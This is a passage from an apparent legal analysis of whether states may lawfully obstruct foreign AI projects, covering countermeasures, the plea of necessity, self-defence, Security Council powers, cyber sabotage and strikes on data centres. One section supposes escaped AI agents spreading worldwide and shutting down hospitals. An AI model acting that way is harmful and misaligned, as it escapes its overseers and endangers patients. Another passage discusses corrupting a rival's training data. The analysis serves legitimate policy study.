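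The ICJ's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change supports Druzin and colleagues' argument a little, because the court said that a state can break its duty to prevent environmental harm by failing to regulate private companies. But they acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. The main treaty on the right to life protects people within a state's jurisdiction, the United States denies that it applies abroad, and China has never ratified it. Even if the argument succeeds, it gives every government a duty to regulate its own companies without giving anyone a right to bomb a government that fails to do so.

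### Sanctions and countermeasures

Many forms of pressure need no special justification. A state is generally free to stop selling chips, refuse visas or end aid, because it has no duty to provide them. A trade treaty may limit this freedom, but most have an exception for national security. Much of the trade pressure that the MIRI agreement would put on outsiders is of this kind.

Stronger measures, such as seizing another government's assets or suspending a treaty, would normally be illegal. A state can justify them as countermeasures, which are breaches of the law in answer to somebody else's breach. The International Law Commission set out the conditions in a separate set of articles in 2001, on state responsibility:

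- The target must have broken a legal duty to the state that responds.
- The response must aim to make the target comply and not to punish it.
- It must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible.
- The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.
- The response must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

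These conditions rule out an air strike and make it hard to justify deleting a model's only copy, which is irreversible. The state that acts also bears the risk of error, because its supposed countermeasure is illegal if the target turns out to have broken no duty.

The same articles also create a timing problem, because a state breaks a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens. If the event is human extinction, that is too late for other states to respond. A duty to take precautions can be more useful, because a state can break it before anyone suffers. In 2015 the ICJ found that Costa Rica had acted unlawfully by building a road beside a border river without first assessing the danger to Nicaragua, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. If a similar duty applied to AI, a government that let a company attempt superintelligence without any assessment, and refused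 to discuss it with other countries, would already be in breach. Other countries could then suspend some of their own obligations until it cooperated.

That is probably the best legal basis for putting pressure on a state before a catastrophe, but no court has applied the underlying duty to AI. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate the technology. A treaty that required governments to assess and report large training runs would give other states a specific obligation to enforce.

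### The plea of necessity

A state may sometimes break an obligation to a country that has done nothing wrong. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state or of the world as a whole.

The Commission's example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British territorial waters. After attempts to salvage the ship failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government objected. Britain's use of bombs against a slow-moving disaster offers only limited support for bombing data centres, because the target was an abandoned wreck at sea rather than a building in Liberia, and the oil was already coming ashore.

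Hungary abandoned its part of a dam project on the Danube because it feared environmental damage, and in 1997 the ICJ rejected its plea of necessity. The court said that a merely possible danger is not imminent, but that a distant danger may count as imminent once it is clearly certain and inevitable. Yudkowsky believes that superintelligence is such a danger, whereas the median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk at 10 per cent. An expected-harm test can justify drastic action against a 10 per cent risk, but the court's test requires something close to certainty.

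The plea is also unavailable to a state that helped create the danger, so the United States and China could hardly rely on it while racing to build the same technology. It cannot excuse aggression either, because the ban on aggression is one of the few rules from which no state may depart. Even if the plea succeeds, the state may still owe compensation.

### Self-defence and the *Caroline*

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The ICJ held in 1986 that a use of force counts as an armed attack only if its scale and effects are serious, though the United States holds that any unlawful use of force counts. The response must also be necessary and proportionate.

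Governments and lawyers have long argued about whether a state must wait to be attacked before using force in self-defence. Those who say it need not usually cite the *Caroline* incident. In December 1837, American sympathisers were using the steamboat *Caroline* to supply rebels against British rule in Canada. A force from Canada crossed the Niagara River at night, set the boat on fire, and sent it towards the falls. At least one American died. In 1841 Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote to the British envoy that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted this test and claimed to have met it.

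Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, separates the cases by time. A state may certainly use force to halt an attack that is under way. If an attack has ended but belongs to a continuing campaign, the state may generally use force to prevent the next one. Lawyers usually call force against an imminent attack anticipatory or pre-emptive, and several scholars would allow it while others would not. If such a right exists, Roscini thinks it applies only when the attack is unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else. Force against an attack that is only possible is usually called preventive, and he finds no basis for it in Article 51 or in the general practice of states.

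Most lawyers reject preventive force, partly because of the wording of Article 51 and partly because almost any state and its rival can each imagine a future attack by the other, so a right to preventive force would permit both to strike. In 2004, a panel of former statesmen and officials that the UN Secretary-General had asked to review the rules wrote, "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." The panel advised states with good evidence of a distant threat to take the matter to the Security Council.

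The best-known test of the idea is Israel's destruction of the Osirak reactor in Iraq on 7 June 1981, which Yudkowsky cites as a precedent for air strikes on data centres. Israel claimed self-defence, arguing that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons and that bombing it after it began operating would spread radiation over Baghdad. Twelve days later, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter. It said Iraq was entitled to redress but imposed no sanctions on Israel.

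As a legal precedent, Osirak therefore counts against preventive strikes, though it also shows that a state can carry one out and suffer little more than a rebuke. Defenders of preventive force can add that few governments protested when Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. The others may have approved, but they may also have disliked Syria or had nothing to gain from a quarrel.

The commentary on the MIRI agreement cites the June 2025 strikes on Iran as another precedent. States do carry out such strikes, as Scher and colleagues say, but a new customary right would require general practice by states that believe it to be lawful, and the practice of two allied governments is not enough. Israel and the United States also described the strikes as self-defence and did not claim a general right to stop other countries from developing dangerous technology. The American legal case for invading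 Iraq in 2003 also relied mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions, although President Bush had publicly defended acting before threats were fully formed.

The strongest argument for loosening the rule is that a state may lose its last chance to act long before an attack is close. Some lawyers would let it use force in this "last window of opportunity" if the enemy has clearly decided to attack. The test could justify striking a hidden terrorist cell that intelligence agents can find today but not tomorrow. Applied to AI, the test would still require an enemy and a planned attack. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, rejected it in June 2025 as legally wrong and dangerous.

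### Letting a machine judge imminence

In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), Grimal and Pollard want to loosen the imminence requirement in a different way. They expect AI systems to predict attacks much further ahead than human analysts can. At present, a state that foresaw in 2021 an attack coming in 2029 could not lawfully use force, because it would have eight years to try something else. Under their proposal, the system would work through every course of events in between, as a chess program does, to work out whether force will be the last resort in 2029. If so, and if acting early would do less harm than waiting, including harm after the war, the state could strike at once.

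They call this position controversial and concede that the law does not generally permit it. They also write about machines that forecast ordinary armed attacks, and their argument does not show that an AI project is itself an attack. At most, it would help a state that expected a rival to use AI against it later.

The chess comparison is also doubtful. A chess program works with fixed rules and complete information about the board, but a government's system would have to predict a secret project, foreign politics and the effects of a technology that does not yet exist. Roscini points out that predictive systems find patterns in existing data and become more accurate with more of it, and there is no data on superintelligences. He also doubts that programmers could turn necessity and proportionality into code, because both depend heavily on context. A prediction that nobody can check would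 be a weak justification for war, and the country under attack might have an AI system that predicted the opposite.

### The Security Council

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can act against a "threat to the peace" without waiting for an armed attack. The Council itself decides what counts as a threat, and can then order sanctions or authorise force. Its decisions bind every UN member, including those that voted against them or had no vote.

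The Council has used this freedom for non-military dangers. In September 2014, in Resolution 2177, it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. About 130 countries co-sponsored the resolution. If a virus can be such a threat, an AI system that could cause a pandemic surely can be too. But the countries with Ebola wanted help, and the Council asked others to send doctors and lift travel restrictions without coercing anyone.

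Security Council Resolution 1540, from April 2004, is closer to a law. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council required every state to ban private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, outlaw helping them do so, and control exports of related materials and technology. The resolution addressed a general danger instead of a particular crisis, and some governments complained that the Council's 15 members were legislating for every other country. A similar resolution could require every state to license large training runs or screen DNA orders. But Resolution 1540 did not authorise anyone to attack a state that failed to comply.

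The Security Council already has the power that advocates of enforcement want, but they would struggle to get the votes. A resolution needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain. A permanent member may vote on a Chapter VII measure even when it is the target, so the United States and China can each block any resolution restricting its own AI. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council in September 2026 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Neither the United States nor China signed a call by 20 countries and the European Union to keep AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body, according to The Indian Express.

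Both governments might still agree to act against a third country, as they did when they voted for sanctions on North Korea. That would be lawful, though it would favour the two most powerful countries just as the MIRI council would.

Scher and colleagues also cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for protective actions. But Chapter VII gives the power to act to the Security Council, not to individual members, so it is a precedent for collective decisions. They also rely on Article 51, which allows self-defence against an armed attack, because the draft treaty treats work on superintelligence anywhere as a threat to every party. But countries cannot turn a research project into an armed attack by agreeing to treat it as one. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and under Article 103 of the Charter, a member's duties to the UN override its duties under any other agreement.

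The treaty would have more legal force between its own members, because they could consent in advance to certain measures on their territory. Members of the African Union have done something similar by giving the Union a right to intervene against genocide and war crimes. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent still counts if the government in power at the time of the intervention objects. Advance consent would not justify a strike on a country that never joined the treaty.

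### Sabotage below the threshold of force

Hackers can interfere with a foreign project without obviously using force. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, report that every government that has addressed whether a cyber operation is a use of force judges it by its consequences. They find wide agreement that an operation qualifies if it causes substantial harm to people or extensive damage to objects. Governments are much less clear about operations with lesser effects.

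Corn and Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI. They think this would probably not amount to force. It might still be unlawful intervention, which requires that one state coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. They judge coercion by the operation's purpose, so an operation meant to dictate China's choices could be coercive, while a carefully limited one might break no rule. They add that they are not recommending such an operation.

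Their conclusion is about as permissive as the subject allows. Just Security's article on AI agents gives more weight to sovereignty and says states may not use such agents to undermine it, for instance by causing physical harm in another country. France has said that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty even without force or coercion. Britain has denied that any such separate rule exists for cyberspace.

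The table applies these tests to several ways of obstructing a foreign AI project. No court has ruled on the use of any of these methods against such a project.

| Action | Probable legal status |
|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips | Lawful, unless a treaty forbids it |
| Corrupting a training run by hacking | Below force, but possibly unlawful intervention or a breach of sovereignty |
| Using malicious code to wreck chips or cooling equipment | Probably force if the damage is extensive |
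| Bombing the data centre | Force, and very likely an armed attack |

Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), sabotage is meant to make a rival give up a project it has chosen to pursue, which looks coercive. Announcing the policy would make it a better deterrent but would also strengthen the victim's legal complaint. The more violent threats raise a separate legal problem, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids threatening force as well as using it. The ICJ said in 1996 that a threat to use force is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A public threat to bomb any data centre where an intelligence recursion begins would therefore probably break the Charter even if no attack followed.

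### An escaped system that is attacking now

Suppose that AI agents belonging to a company in one country have spread to computers around the world and are shutting down hospitals in another. Imminence is no longer an issue, because the harm has begun. If many patients are dying, the scale and effects could match those of an armed attack. The intrusions of 2026 were far below this level.

It is less clear who the attacker would be. Schmitt and Pakkam explain that Article 2(4) covers only acts that the law attributes to a state, usually because its own forces or people under its direction carried them out. Escaped agents would be acting against everybody's instructions. Some governments claim a right of self-defence against private groups when the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop them, as the United States did when it attacked Islamic State in Syria in 2014. Many others reject this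 claim. An escaped AI would be even harder to fit into the rule than a private group, since perhaps nobody meant to attack anyone. The ICJ considered intent in a 2003 case about attacks on ships in the Gulf, when it examined whether a missile and mines had been aimed at the United States in particular.

Force would also have to be necessary, and it usually would not be, because the host government would be glad to help. OpenAI was able to stop its own agents once it tried. The new US-China channel for reporting AI incidents makes it harder for either government to claim it had no time to ask the other for help. Lee suggests in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* that emergency arrangements like this may be the most that rival governments can agree on for now.

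If the host refused, the victims would have several options short of war. A government that knew about the attack and did nothing would almost certainly have broken its duty of due diligence, so the victims could take countermeasures. They could also break into the infected machines and delete the agents. This might violate the host's sovereignty, but the plea of necessity fits it well, because the danger would be grave and present and removing rogue software would do the host little harm. Germany and the Netherlands have accepted that the plea can apply to cyber operations. Bombing would be much harder to justify and would accomplish little against copies spread over thousands of computers.

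### A training run that might succeed next year

Suppose that a company expects to produce a superintelligence within a year, its government approves, and many scientists think that the system could kill everyone. Nobody is planning an attack. In Roscini's scheme, the danger counts as a possible future attack at most, and an accident is not normally an attack. So other states could not justify force as self-defence, even if the scientists are right about the danger.

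Necessity cannot justify bombing another state, for the same reasons it cannot justify any other use of force against one. It might excuse a lesser breach, such as ignoring a trade agreement, if the AI project was certain to end in disaster and nothing else could stop it. Countermeasures would be easier to defend if the state hosting the project had refused to assess the risk or consult anyone. The Security Council could order a halt, unless the host state or its protector had a veto.

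People who expect AI to cause extinction can object that these rules assume somebody will survive a mistake. They can also cite the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the court could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

That opinion helps them less than it seems to, because it concerned which weapons a state may use once it has a right to defend itself, and did not extend that right to new kinds of danger. The objection is still serious, and it exposes a gap in the law, which has no rule for a peaceful project that might end the world by accident. But the same gap would let a government bomb a laboratory because of a mistaken forecast. A state convinced of the danger might decide to break the law and accept the consequences, but it could not honestly call the strike lawful enforcement.

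### A rival close to military dominance

The legal basis for force is weakest in the final case, where one state's AI is about to make it so strong that no other could resist it. Its rivals fear what it may do, but it has attacked nobody. The ICJ held in 1986 that international law sets no limit on a state's level of armaments unless the state has accepted one. Corn and Jensen apply similar reasoning to AI. They find it extremely unlikely that China's development of the technology would amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, and they think that in most cases it is not unlawful intervention either, so there would usually be no unlawful act to justify countermeasures.

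Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as "preventive sabotage" in response to an "aggressive bid" for dominance. Both adjectives raise legal problems. Aggression means the use of armed force by one state against another, and a research programme does not meet that definition, even if it seeks dominance. Most lawyers also say that a state may not use force preventively.

A rival could lawfully spend more on its own defences, form alliances, withhold chips or negotiate a limit. If the leading state began preparing a particular attack, it would again matter whether that attack was imminent, and AI might shorten the time available to decide. The rule against preventive attack is hard on a weaker country that can see its chances of resisting disappear. But it also protects that country, because a stronger neighbour would have the same right to attack preventively and would usually be better able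 to use it.

### Data centres in a war that has already begun

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which replied with hundreds of drones and missiles against targets in neighbouring Gulf states, including commercial data centres. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, causing fires and power cuts. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, perhaps by a drone landing nearby. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and delivery apps. *Clouds of war* (2026), published by UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, calls the attacks the first documented case of armed forces deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

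Iranian state television said the attacks were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. They were part of a wider war, not an attempt to stop anyone from developing dangerous AI, so they set no precedent for enforcing limits on AI. Just Security's analysis covers only the rules for choosing targets once fighting has started, not whether Iran had any right to use force against the Emirates and Bahrain.

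Under those rules, a data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Its present use or a firmly expected future use can qualify it, but having once trained a model that an army now uses is not enough. If there is doubt, the attacker must presume that the building is civilian and not attack it. There is no public evidence that armed forces were using these centres.

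Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, think the Iranian attacks were probably war crimes. They report that American and Israeli forces responded by bombing at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. They say too little is known to judge those strikes, which may also have been unlawful. When soldiers use a data centre, hospitals and water companies may still depend on servers in the same building. The United States and Israel hold that military use makes the whole building a target, and would not count the damage to its civilian servers, whereas the International Committee of the Red Cross would.
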